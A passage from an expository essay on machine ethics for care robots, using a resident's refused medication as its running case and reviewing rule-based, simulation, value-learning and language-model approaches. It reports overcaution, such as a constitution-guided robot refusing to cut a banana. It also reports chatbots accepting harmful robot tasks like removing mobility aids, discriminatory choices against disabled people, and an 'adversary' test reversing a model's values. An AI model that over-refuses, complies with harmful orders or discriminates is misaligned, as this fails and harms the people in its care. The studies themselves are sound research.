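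A related tool checks a robot's design against the rules. In one version of ALMI, the engineers let the robot finish its current job before dealing with an emergency. The tool produced a sequence in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot called for help too late.

Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, asked eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a doctor and a psychologist, to write rules for various systems. The software found 40 problems in the 233 rules they wrote. It checks for rules that can't be triggered without a violation, rules that clash in particular situations, redundant rules, and sets of rules that block something the system should do or allow something it should not. In a trial with four people, all of them understood and fixed problems faster with a newer version that left out irrelevant details, though some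 of the gain came from autocomplete.

### Rules in a working robot

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) ran such rules while a robot was operating. Their imagined robot works in a rehabilitation centre, where it guides patients with diabetes through exercises and meals. A separate program monitors the conditions relevant to nine SLEEC rules, works out which instruction applies, and passes it to the robot's ordinary control software. Staff could change a rule without rebuilding the robot.

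They generated 750 cases with random conditions, and the program chose the expected action in every one, nearly always in under a tenth of a second. They also demonstrated one of the rules on ARI, a humanoid robot. In the 750 cases, they fed the conditions straight into the program, so the test didn't include camera or microphone errors. The perfect score shows that the program follows its rules, but not that the robot would detect that a patient is in pain or that the rules are good.

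De Sanctis and colleagues describe a rule with exceptions for a robot that guides a patient through exercises. If she stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If she has done fewer repetitions than expected, it encourages her instead. If it has already encouraged her, it asks what she wants to do, and if the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues made the robot consider physical problems only after it has encouraged her, because they wanted to avoid needless interruptions. A woman who stops because her knee hurts will therefore hear some encouragement first. They say the robot's basic programming should deal with severe problems, outside these rules, which would help if she collapsed but probably not if she only winced.

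The refusal case is open to the same mistake. A care home might write this rule:

- When a resident refuses a dose, record the refusal and leave her in peace,
- unless the doctor has marked the drug as critical, in which case ask her why,
- unless she says that it makes her ill or gives no clear answer, in which case call a nurse.

If each exception applies only when the one before it does, a resident who says her vitamin tablets make her sick will never get a nurse, because vitamins aren't critical. Software could find this gap only if somebody had listed "resident feels ill and nobody knows" among the outcomes to prevent.

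Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, study a similar conflict, in which a care robot must either obey a user or prevent the harm of missing a critical medicine. They have people make the choice in advance using a decision ladder, a diagram of the information and options that lead to a decision. Borrowing an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, they ask these people to imagine that they don't know what their own position will be, so that any of them might turn out to be the patient. The robot then follows the resulting rules. Townsend and colleagues do not claim that the people will choose correctly.

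SLEEC rules do well on consistency and on checks in advance, better than GenEth or METHAD. But their coverage is always incomplete, as Townsend and colleagues admit, quoting Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance.

Sensor errors are the biggest untested weakness. Suppose a resident asks for the curtains to be opened four times a week while undressed, and the robot wrongly classifies her as dressed one time in twenty. It will then expose her to the street about once every five weeks, even though it follows its rule exactly. The home could reduce this by having the robot ask whenever it is unsure, but someone has to add that to the rules.

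Acceptability depends on who writes and reviews the rules. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped to choose ALMI's tasks. De Sanctis and colleagues had four experts review their rules, all academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC methods. No patient or nurse took part in that review. The reviewers improved several rules. Under one revised rule, the robot asks a patient's preference when she wants the door closed for privacy but the room is too warm. The curtain rule doesn't include a question like this.

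### Robots that simulate what will happen

A robot that could predict the results of its actions and avoid the bad ones would not need a rule for every situation. Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu tried this in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), with small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for people. The robot under test repeatedly simulated its possible next moves and predicted where it and the "person" would end up. If it predicted that the "person" would fall into a hole, it moved to intercept them. This worked with one "person". When two headed for the hole at once, the robot often switched back and forth between them, and in 14 of 33 runs it saved neither.

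Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield later put a similar system into humanoid robots, as a separate layer that checks the robot's plans and can replace them. In another paper, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, they showed that a small change to the program could make a helpful robot competitive or aggressive, because a robot that can predict which outcome is best for a person can also predict which is worst.

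To handle a refusal, the robot would simulate all four of its options and predict, for each, whether the resident takes the tablet, how she feels about it, and how a missed dose affects her. A robot can predict quite well where someone walking in a straight line will be in two seconds, but predicting how a frightened woman will react to a third reminder is harder. *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Chen, Arkin and colleagues, also objects that the method needs an accurate model of the person, which is often unavailable.

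The main attraction of simulation is that it could in principle cover situations no rule-writer foresaw. But its predictions are only as accurate as its model of the resident, and an inspector can't verify that model without testing it with her. Somebody must still set the penalties. For now, simulation suits physical dangers, such as a resident walking towards a wet floor, better than refusals.

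### Cases from several moral theories

People disagree about which moral theory is right, and Chen and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Penn State, designed a robot that isn't tied to one. It stores separate sets of cases for utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care, virtue ethics, and "folk morality", meaning the opinions of ordinary adults. Someone picks a set beforehand, and the robot finds the case in it most like the present situation and uses that case to choose an action.

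Chen and colleagues' test task is close to the refusal case. An older person practises sorting pills while a small humanoid robot gives feedback. When the person makes a mistake, the robot can give an accurate assessment or offer false encouragement so that they carry on. To create the cases, the researchers surveyed 100 people through an online marketplace and got valid answers from 22 ethics experts in early 2020.

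The robot distinguishes four situations, based on whether the person's performance is acceptable or poor and whether they are calm or frustrated. It cannot record which pill the person misplaced, and false encouragement after a mistake with a heart drug could be dangerous. Chen and colleagues say they could add more detail, but they would then need new cases to match.

The robot picks its action at random, using probabilities taken from the surveys. If the probability of false encouragement were 70%, the robot would deceive the same person, in the same mood and after the same mistake, about seven times in ten and tell the truth the rest of the time. This plainly fails the consistency test. A split among experts is a reason to ask the person what kind of feedback they want, or at least to settle on one policy, rather than to choose at random.

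Keeping several theories also shifts the disagreement to the set of cases, which someone still has to choose. That might suit a care home that wants to consult its residents about the choice. Chen and colleagues were still implementing the system and planning studies with people, so they report the survey and the design but no results on whether anyone found the robot's behaviour acceptable. They mention an earlier questionnaire in which most participants accepted deception that benefited them, even though it lowered their trust, but that study covered only people at low risk.

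### A robot that learns one resident's values

All these methods apply the same ethics to every resident, which was Misselhorn's objection to the Andersons' work. One resident would accept a health risk to keep her privacy, while another would happily be watched all day to stay safe. Both preferences are reasonable and don't need an ethicist's correction.

Misselhorn's alternative is a care system that learns how its own user weighs such values. Designers fix the framework, including which values count. The system then builds a profile of the user's priorities in a training phase and keeps adjusting it during everyday use. Misselhorn thinks of the system as carrying out the user's own moral views in the user's home. Suppose that a resident has a slight cough and has refused to take her tablet. A system that had learned how highly she values privacy might ask her about it without telling her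 daughter, while the system of a neighbour who values privacy less would phone the family at once.

This design is the most acceptable of the designs to the user, though relatives and nurses may like it less. It is harder to check in advance, because an inspector cannot know what the system will learn after it is approved. The fixed framework could reduce this problem. For example, if the robot may learn how often to remind a patient but may never hide a tablet in her food, the inspector needs to check that limit only once.

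Some engineers are working towards this, though slowly. De Sanctis and colleagues suggest that homes could adapt rules to individual users, and that a robot might negotiate with them, but they tested neither idea. Calinescu and colleagues say that handling norms nobody knows until the robot meets its user is an open problem. It is hard to let the rules change without losing the guarantees that came from checking them. *Design of a Robotic Therapy Companion from a Value-Sensitive and Technical Perspective* (Zhong, Gachnang and Schmiedel, 2024) outlines a conceptual plan for a humanoid robot for older people that would act on human values.

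### When the user develops dementia

Misselhorn designed her system for people who need physical help but can still make basic decisions about their lives. Many of them will later develop dementia, and a robot that has been in someone's home for years won't necessarily detect the change.

A robot that learns a patient's values from her reactions can record a symptom of her illness as one of those values. For example, a woman might tell the robot, while she is well, that she would rather miss an occasional dose than have staff fussing over her. In the earlier calculation, an unwanted call to the nurse had a penalty of 3 and a harmful missed dose a penalty of 10, so the robot called once the chance of harm passed 0.3. The robot might then add 0.5 to the penalty for calling each time she reacts angrily to a nurse. If, two years later, she has dementia, no longer recognises the nurses and shouts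 at four of them, the penalty rises to 5 and the threshold to 0.5. The robot would then no longer call anyone if she refused a drug and the chance of harm was 0.4, even though she now needs more help.

Stopping the learning would avoid this, but the robot could then miss changes in her that deserve respect. The woman who hated fuss may now be lonely and delighted by every visitor, and a robot that kept nurses away because of an old profile would make her miserable. Ronald Dworkin gave priority to the wishes a person formed while capable, whereas Rebecca Dresser gave priority to the interests of the person as she is now.

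A sensible compromise would let the robot keep learning what comforts her, such as which nurse she likes and what time of day suits her, because mistakes there do little harm and are easy to reverse. But the robot should stop adjusting how much risk she accepts as soon as anyone doubts her capacity, and a person who knows her should review the profile. The robot can help by reporting sudden changes. If a woman who had no angry reactions in two years has four in a month, the robot should call the nurse, whatever the profile recommends.

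Even then, a single weight for "autonomy" leaves out part of the problem. *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (Li, 2022) discusses a robot that stops a user from leaving a building for safety reasons. If the user can't make safe decisions alone, letting the robot make this one may support her autonomy in one respect while taking away her freedom to decide in another. Li argues that designers usually treat autonomy as belonging to an isolated individual, and should also consider the relationships through which a person exercises it. For example, the daughter of a woman with dementia may know that her mother's "no" before breakfast usually means "not yet", which a robot that learns only from the mother's own behaviour would miss.

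### Ethics in the design and the care practice

Another group of writers would focus the ethical effort on something other than a robot's moral reasoning. Li opens with a nursing home in Suzhou, China, where a company tried out a robot for dealing with urine and faeces. A caregiver told her that users had to lie still in a particular position and that the machine rubbed against their skin, so staff went back to doing the job themselves. The failure had nothing to do with moral reasoning, and even perfect rules about consent would not have stopped the rubbing.

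Aimee van Wynsberghe, who with Robbins opposed machines that reason about ethics, proposed an alternative in *Designing Robots for Care* (2013). In her care-centred value-sensitive design, she starts from a particular care practice, such as lifting or bathing, in a particular place, and asks what makes it good care. She takes her criteria from the care ethicist Joan Tronto: attentiveness to needs, responsibility for meeting them, competence in doing so, and responsiveness between the carer and the person cared for. When a nurse lifts a patient, the nurse also looks at the patient, touches her and notices how she is. A robot that lifts without supervision removes this contact, but a machine that a nurse operates or wears can take the weight while the nurse stays in the room.

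In *Trust in and Ethical Design of Carebots* (2021), Gary Chan Kok Yew finds existing guidelines too general and without a central framework. He proposes the ethics of care as that framework, arguing that its principles are concrete enough to guide designers, agree with the main ethical theories and help to preserve trust.

For medicines, designers taking this approach would first ask what a medication round is for. If it is also the nurse's chance to see how each resident is doing, the best robot may be one that brings the trolley, checks the labels and leaves the talking to the nurse. The robot would then rarely have to deal with a resident's refusal. This approach is probably the safest when a sensor fails, because a nurse is present, and the people affected help to design the system. It is harder to verify, because no software can prove that a care practice is attentive.

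Where there aren't enough nurses, the approach has the same weakness as the proposal that a robot should just report every refusal. A robot alone with a resident at night must do something when she refuses, and any fixed response its designer gives it is a rule. The two approaches are closer than they seem, because the SLEEC method also leaves moral judgement to people. Townsend and colleagues don't expect to build empathy into a robot and instead look for it in the people who design and program it. A home could use care-centred design to decide which tasks to give the robot, and checked rules to govern how it does them.

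### What standards and European law require

Care homes get little specific guidance on using care robots. Leineweber and colleagues note that nobody has developed relevant standards for social robots in care settings. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers the safety of personal care robots and deals mainly with physical hazards. BS 8611, a British guide to ethical robot design published in 2016 and revised in 2023, covers how designers should identify ethical hazards and reduce the risks, but it is voluntary.

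The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. A medication robot could count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, while a simple companion robot might not. The Act also requires anyone using an emotion-recognition system to tell the people exposed to it, which would affect a robot that opens the curtains when its user seems distressed.

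The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even when they apply, the law will not settle how long a robot should respect a refusal before it calls someone. A right to override the robot also helps little at night if the only nurse on duty is two floors away.

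## Language models as the source of the judgement

GenEth's principle and the SLEEC rules both depend on someone anticipating a situation, or at least its relevant features. Suppose a resident refuses her tablet because her sister died an hour after taking one that looked the same. Hardly any rule-writer would have anticipated that, but a language model can still produce a sensible reply. Language models are therefore the strongest challenge so far to the claim that robots cannot make ethical judgements.

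### From a refusal to a robot's action

A language model works on tokens, which are numbers that stand for pieces of words, so the robot first has to turn the scene into tokens. Speech recognition transcribes what the resident said, and the robot's software adds facts from her record, such as the name of the drug. A program can describe a camera image in words, or a newer model can convert the image to tokens itself.

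*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes SayCan, an early method for turning text into action. For each action on the robot's list, the language model estimates how likely a short description of that action is to come next after the instruction. A second estimate gives the chance that the robot could complete the action. The robot multiplies the two and performs the action with the highest product.

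Suppose the text says that a resident has refused her heart tablet and felt sick yesterday, and that the robot's connection to the nurse's phone is poor. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Action | Model's probability | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Ask how she feels | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Remind her later | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
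| Call a nurse | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The robot asks how she feels, although the model rated calling a nurse more highly. Preferring actions that will probably work makes sense when a robot is fetching an apple, but a call to a nurse may be worth attempting even if it might not get through. This way of combining the numbers therefore contains a questionable ethical choice that the language model didn't make.

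Newer systems often pair a model that reasons about the scene with a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), on a family of robot models from Google DeepMind, describes several layers of safety. The lowest layer prevents collisions, such as the robot's arm hitting a resident. The upper layers reason about whether an action is safe and keep the conversation respectful, and only they could take account of a resident saying no.

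GenEth needed an ethicist to score each action on each duty, whereas a language model needs only a sentence such as "she says they make her dizzy, and she fell last week" to bring up the dangers of another fall and a missed dose, and the patient's right to decide. The old objection that robots cannot consider both sides of an unforeseen case is therefore out of date, at least in words, though this does not show that the model will choose well.

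### What models choose in medical dilemmas

Experts often disagree about hard cases in medical ethics, so a tester must either decide which answers count as right or compare models with people. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve models with 25 physicians in the United States. A language model drafted dilemmas from cases in the medical literature, and physicians reviewed 110 of them and rejected 60. Each of the remaining 50 offers two medically reasonable recommendations that favour different values. In one, a doctor has to decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily, which would protect the patient but violate their autonomy. Each model answered every case ten times, and each physician answered every case once.

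On average, the models' written answers mentioned 86% of the values at stake, with the two sides of each dilemma weighted equally. But a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. The physicians were much more divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option got more than 70% of their votes. The models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians.

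Consistency was one of the tests of a reliable framework, but it also has a drawback. A patient who dislikes one doctor's advice can ask another, who may well disagree. If a company puts the same model in a hundred care homes, every resident gets judgements based on the same priorities, and asking again won't get them a second opinion.

To estimate those priorities, Chandak and colleagues used something close to GenEth's duty differentials, scoring an option +1 for promoting a value, −1 for violating it and 0 otherwise. For each model they looked for the four weights that best predicted its choices in this formula, where *d* is the difference in score on each value:

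log-odds of choosing the first option = *w*₁ × *d*(autonomy) + *w*₂ × *d*(beneficence) + *w*₃ × *d*(non-maleficence) + *w*₄ × *d*(justice)

They then converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%. The physicians as a group gave autonomy a share of 43.7%. Eight of the models fell within the range of distances from the group's profile that covered 95% of the individual physicians, and Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were the closest. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy a share of only 6% to 13%. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) write in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* that autonomy often takes precedence when the four principles conflict, so these shares are strikingly low.

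But the shares make the differences look larger than they are. In Chandak and colleagues' conversion, a value whose weight is 0.5 higher than another's gets almost seven times the share. Yet if one option promotes the first value and violates the second, and the other option does the reverse, the formula predicts that the first option will be chosen only 73% of the time. The shares also depend on how people score the options. When eight physicians scored them again, the order of the four values stayed the same for only two of the twelve models, although GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the panel. It is fairly safe to conclude that some models had different priorities from these physicians, but the percentages are rough. They also apply only to the versions tested, and developers have since released newer ones.

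By contrast, most models tested in *PrinciplismQA* (2025) did best on medical ethics questions about autonomy and justice and struggled with beneficence, often putting the patient's choice or fairness above the best medical outcome. Further training on medical material improved their answers on beneficence. The two results are compatible, because a model can answer questions about autonomy well and still give it little weight in a forced choice, and the studies used different models and cases. But they don't justify telling a care home that language models in general respect refusals too much or too little.

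Agreement among models is also only moderate. For *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short dilemmas, each with a proposed action, and had five models answer yes or no to each one three times. On average, two models gave the same answer 79% of the time. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 approved between 39% and 44% of the time, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B approved 17% of the time. Llama's answers never changed between runs, and it typically reported 80% confidence in them. A program that answers no to nearly everything can be perfectly consistent, so neither Llama's consistency nor its reported confidence shows that it weighed the considerations in each dilemma.

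Mitsuyama and colleagues set no reference answers, so their results don't show which model was right. Neither their three reviewers nor the panel of 25 physicians included a nurse, though nurses deal with refused tablets far more often than doctors do.

### When the wording or the patient changes

A good judge should give the same verdict when only the wording of a case changes, but may need to give a different one when the facts change. Chandak and colleagues tested this on three models by rewriting the sentences that carried the ethical conflict. Rewording alone, however extensive, changed the models' recommendations less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the researchers ran the same text again. When they reversed the values in those sentences, for example so that a patient no longer wanted something they had wanted before, the figure rose to 23%.

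The first result is reassuring. The second is harder to interpret, because the models kept their recommendation about three-quarters of the time after a change that was meant to matter. Sometimes this may have been correct, since the remaining reasons could still have favoured the same option, but sometimes the models may have given too little weight to what the patient wanted. The average doesn't show how often each happened, so someone would have to review the cases and judge which recommendations should have changed.

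*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) uses a more direct measure of how patients' stated preferences affect a model's advice. It compares the advice with and without the preference and divides the shift by the largest possible shift, four points, so a two-point shift scores 0.5. A separate measure records whether the model acknowledges the preference. Separating the two is useful for the refusal case, because a robot could say "I understand that you'd rather not" every time and then repeat the reminder unchanged.

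Details that have nothing to do with the patient can also affect a model's judgement. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), models chose options favouring autonomy or beneficence much more often when an individual or a medical team was deciding than when a committee was. That may be partly reasonable, since committees often have to share out resources. But a robot whose instructions begin "You assist the care team" might therefore respond to a refusal differently from one whose instructions begin "You carry out the policy of the home", even if nobody intended a difference.

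Changes to the patient are harder to test fairly, because some of them should affect the decision. A missed dose may be more dangerous for a woman of 90 than for one of 50. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) dealt with this problem by varying eight demographic and social attributes while keeping clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit the same, across 30,618 choices between two patients made by a GPT-5 chat model. Their cases were about who should get a scarce resource, but the method would also work for refusals. A tester could keep the drug, the danger and the patient's words the same, add that she uses a wheelchair, and see whether the robot becomes quicker to call a nurse.

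Language models already show evidence of bias in clinical decisions. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of the Chinese models Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, found that Qwen suggested a lower need for pain medication for women and more transfers for uninsured patients. These decisions weren't ethical dilemmas, but a robot that underestimates a woman's pain will also give too little weight to stomach pain as her reason for refusing a tablet.

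### Robots and harmful instructions

In the best-known study of discrimination by robots that run on language models, Azeem and colleagues used the SayCan method on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, changing only the description of the person. GPT-3.5 gave blind and paralysed people a low level of trust as partners in a manufacturing task. To cook dinner, it nearly always picked a non-disabled person over a disabled one, whatever the disability. Mistral 7B chose a sad face for the robot to show to people described as "old" or "elderly".

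In a second experiment, Azeem and colleagues gave four chatbots a list of tasks for a robot and had them rate each as acceptable or unacceptable. Of the 31 harmful tasks on the list, HuggingChat (running Llama 2) accepted ten, ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) eight, Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one. All four accepted the instruction to take away people's mobility aids, which would leave someone who can't walk without a frame confined to her chair.

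The chatbots' responses depended heavily on the wording. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph the shower room every 15 minutes. These two had apparently learned to reject the term without recognising the behaviour it describes. The mobility aids may have been difficult for a related reason. Care workers routinely move walking frames, which is wrong when the owner has not agreed, but the instruction did not mention the lack of agreement.

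Azeem and colleagues ran each prompt once and counted a model as unsafe if it failed a single task. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to allow a machine into a home, but it gives little indication of how often failures would happen. More importantly, the chatbots date from December 2023. Their failures are good evidence that fluent models can miss obvious harm, and a good reason to repeat the test, but they don't show what current models would do.

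### Constitutions for robots

Engineers can make such failures less likely by giving the model written rules and having it check each instruction against them. These rules, called a robot constitution, are written in ordinary language and placed at the start of the model's input. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at Google DeepMind that writes them automatically. The system starts with a photograph of an ordinary home or office. A model proposes a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator adds it. The model then generates good and bad instructions for the scene, and a rule that would prevent the bad ones. To improve a rule, the system looks for a situation in which following it would be a mistake, amends the rule to cover that situation, and repeats.

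This is close to how SLEEC groups write their exceptions, but a model does most of the writing and people review the result. The rules also stay in ordinary language, so software can't prove that they never conflict, and the model has to interpret them each time it applies them.

Sermanet and colleagues tested constitutions on ASIMOV, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable, which they drew from robot images, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. Human raters supplied the reference answers. The researchers also ran an "adversary" version, which told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to obey its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

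| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's best score, 84.3%, is the average of the last row. A long constitution helped most when the model had been told to reverse its values. Under normal conditions, the two-line "Good Person" constitution did slightly better than one as long as a short novel, and the gain over no constitution was only about five points. That comparison isn't quite fair, because without a constitution the model had to answer a different, vaguer question. Care home staff could read two lines and discuss them with residents, but they could hardly check the 300,000 characters of the longest constitution for mistakes in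 advance.

The rules can also fail in ordinary situations. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Another generated constitution includes a rule to put human safety and well-being first and a rule to "obtain consent before performing any actions". When a resident refuses a heart drug, the first rule is a reason to keep trying, while the second is a reason to stop. No rule in the constitution settles this conflict, so the model has to weigh the two on its own. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can conflict and leave detecting conflicts to future work.

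Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model, and Google has changed both its robots and its tests. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which tests whether models can judge the risk and severity of injuries, including from video, and keep to a robot's physical limits. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) added ASIMOV-Agentic along with its Gemini Robotics 2 models. It tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and requests human help when uncertain. Requesting help is the closest of these to what a robot needs to do when a resident refuses a tablet. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting nearby people, and calls the new reasoning model its safest. This is Google's assessment of its own product, and better detection of people does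 not show that a robot would respect what they say.

### Judgement or patterns of moral talk

A language model that gives a good answer about a refused tablet may have made a judgement, at least in the sense of processing the reasons that bear on the case. Or it may have reproduced the way people write about such cases, in which a mention of "autonomy" tends to precede a recommendation to respect the patient's wishes. *Ethical Imperatives for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Clinical Nursing* is closer to the second interpretation, describing language models as working from statistical patterns in text "rather than performing logical reasoning or interpreting meaning as humans do".

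We can't tell what a language model learned just from knowing that it was trained to continue text. It could continue a passage about a refusal by copying phrases, or by keeping track of who wants what and what would happen to them, since that helps to predict the next sentence. Nurses also learn much of their moral vocabulary from other people, and we don't conclude from this that they can't make ethical judgements.

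The two interpretations predict different behaviour, so experiments can help distinguish them. If a model relies on familiar phrases, its verdicts should change when the wording changes, but not when the facts change and the wording stays nearly the same. The chatbots that rejected "sexual predation" but not the shower-room photographs fit this description. The newer models Chandak and colleagues tested fit it less well, because reversing the values affected their answers much more than rewording did. But a language model drafted those cases from published ones, so the situations may have been familiar. A better test would use refusals that nurses had encountered at work but never written down, in pairs that differ by one important fact.

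A language model's explanation is weaker evidence of why it made a recommendation than it seems. When a GenEth robot says that it notified the nurse because of the harm, the harm condition in its principle did produce that action. A language model's explanation is more text from the same process that produced the recommendation, and it may omit the factor that decided it. Chandak and colleagues found that the models devoted more of their answers to the values that supported their choice. Honest reasoning would produce this pattern, but so would deciding first and looking for arguments afterwards.

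A tester can check a stated reason by removing it from the case. Suppose the robot calls a nurse and says it did so because the tablets make the resident sick. The tester runs the case again without the sickness. If the robot still calls, either the sickness wasn't the reason or another fact, such as the importance of the drug, was enough alone. Running the case with a vitamin instead of the drug would help to show which. The tester should also change facts that the robot never mentions, such as the resident's accent. If that changes the action, the explanation was incomplete at best. Researchers can also look for the internal activity that represents a value and alter it to see whether the decision changes. Chandak and colleagues say it is still an open question whether models represent the four principles internally in a way that affects their decisions.

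People would not pass these tests perfectly either. Chandak and colleagues cite earlier work in which physicians' decisions didn't match the priorities they stated. An unreliable explanation therefore doesn't prove that no judgement took place, but it does mean that a care home should assess a robot by what it does across many varied refusals and treat its explanations as claims to check.

On present evidence, the better recent models respond to morally relevant facts and don't just repeat stock phrases. How reliably they do this is much less clear, and the experiments don't show that they understand why those facts matter to anyone.

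### Noticing that there is a dilemma

In nearly all these tests, as in the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test, somebody had already done part of the work by defining the dilemma. The typical dilemma that Mitsuyama and colleagues wrote is 18 words long and comes with a question about what to do. Chandak and colleagues stated what the patient or the patient's representative wanted, avoided any obvious third option and made the decision difficult to postpone. They needed these restrictions to compare the answers, and they acknowledge that the design leaves out gathering information, consulting and negotiating. Those are most of what a good nurse does when a patient refuses a tablet. Two of the robot's four options, asking the patient about the refusal and calling a nurse, are the kind that the test was designed to exclude.

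On a ward, a care robot's language model has to recognise an ethical question from images and speech before it can judge it. For example, a resident who is brought a tablet says "leave it there, love" and turns towards the window. She may mean to take it after her programme, or she may have been hiding tablets in a drawer for a week. If the model treats this as an ordinary delivery, it won't apply whatever skill it has with dilemmas. If it detects 70% of the refusals that need thought and handles 90% of those correctly, it gets only 63% right overall. A written test would put it at 90% because the test presents the dilemma directly.

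Azeem and colleagues found some evidence that prompting chatbots to consider ethics improves their decisions. When the chatbots rated only how difficult each task was, about a fifth of the resulting decisions to go ahead or stop were wrong. When they also rated whether the task was acceptable, about an eighth were wrong. Those were old models, but a designer could easily try the same approach with a new one by having it check, before every action, whether anybody has objected or might object. This would cause more false alarms, and residents would face more questions about simple requests such as a cup of tea.

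Newer tests do examine whether models notice problems unprompted, but these are mostly physical dangers. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that rule-following and yes-or-no tests don't adequately show whether a model understands the hazards around it. Their test has 1,632 tasks across 844 visual scenes, some covering a single moment and others a longer sequence of actions. A similar test for care could hide refusals in recordings of ordinary medication rounds, give the model no hint that ethics was involved, and count the refusals it noticed and its false alarms. Nurses would have to supply the reference answers, and they would sometimes disagree about whether a remark such as "leave it there, love" was a refusal.

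## Understanding a patient and answering well

The nurses' third objection was that robots cannot respond adequately to what a patient says or shows. To do so, a robot has to complete at least five steps. It must perceive the resident's words and signs, work out what she means, recognise what she is asking of whoever looks after her, give a suitable answer, and put things right if it has misunderstood her. For example, a resident who says "Leave it there, love" could mean no, later or just thank you, so a robot that registers a possible refusal still has to find out which she means.

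Small error rates add up over these steps. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each of the first four steps goes right 90% of the time and that errors are independent. All four go right in about 66% of exchanges (0.9⁴). If the robot notices and corrects half of the failed exchanges, about 83% succeed. To reach 83% without repair, each step would have to go right more than 95% of the time.

### Four reasons for the same refusal

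Suppose four residents each refuse a heart tablet, saying "I don't want it." The first has thought about it for weeks, knows the risks, and has decided the tablet isn't worth the dizziness it causes. The second feels sick. The third choked on a tablet last week and is afraid of choking again. The fourth is lonely and has learned that whoever brings the tablet leaves as soon as she has swallowed it.

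| Reason for the refusal | Possible signs | What she is asking for | A suitable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered decision | Steady voice, same answer as yesterday | Respect for her decision | Accept it and make sure the nurse knows |
| Nausea | Untouched supper, hand on her stomach | Relief | Ask about it and tell the nurse before the next dose |
| Fear of choking | Tense face, eyes on the tablet | Safety and reassurance | Stay with her and call the nurse |
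| Wish for company | Starts a conversation, asks the robot to stay | Someone to talk to | Talk to her, and arrange a visit |

An answer that suits one of these women can be wrong for another. Soothing the woman who has made up her mind would be patronising and might reasonably annoy her. If the robot accepts the lonely woman's refusal and leaves, it respects her words but misses that she wanted company. Staying to chat only when she refuses is no better, because it teaches her to refuse. The robot should keep her company whether or not she takes the tablet.

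The reasons also mix. A woman may feel sick and be lonely, and she may mention only the sickness because it is less embarrassing.

### Hearing the words

Engineers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the program replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number of words the person said. If a resident says "I don't want it now" and the transcript reads "I want it now", one word in five is missing, so the error rate is 20%. If the transcript reads "I don't want that now", the rate is also 20%, but the error is harmless. A care home that wants to know whether a robot can recognise a refusal needs a different figure, the rate at which the robot mistakes a "no" for a "yes" or a "yes" for a "no".

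Old age, a stroke or dementia can make speech quieter, slurred or halting, and speech recognition programs trained mostly on clear speech tend to make more errors with it. Pauses cause a separate problem, because the robot has to decide when the speaker has finished. A resident who is offered a tablet might say, "I don't want ... to be a nuisance, but could I have more water with it?" If the robot stops listening after a second of silence, it could transcribe her first words accurately and still record a refusal when she was about to take the tablet.

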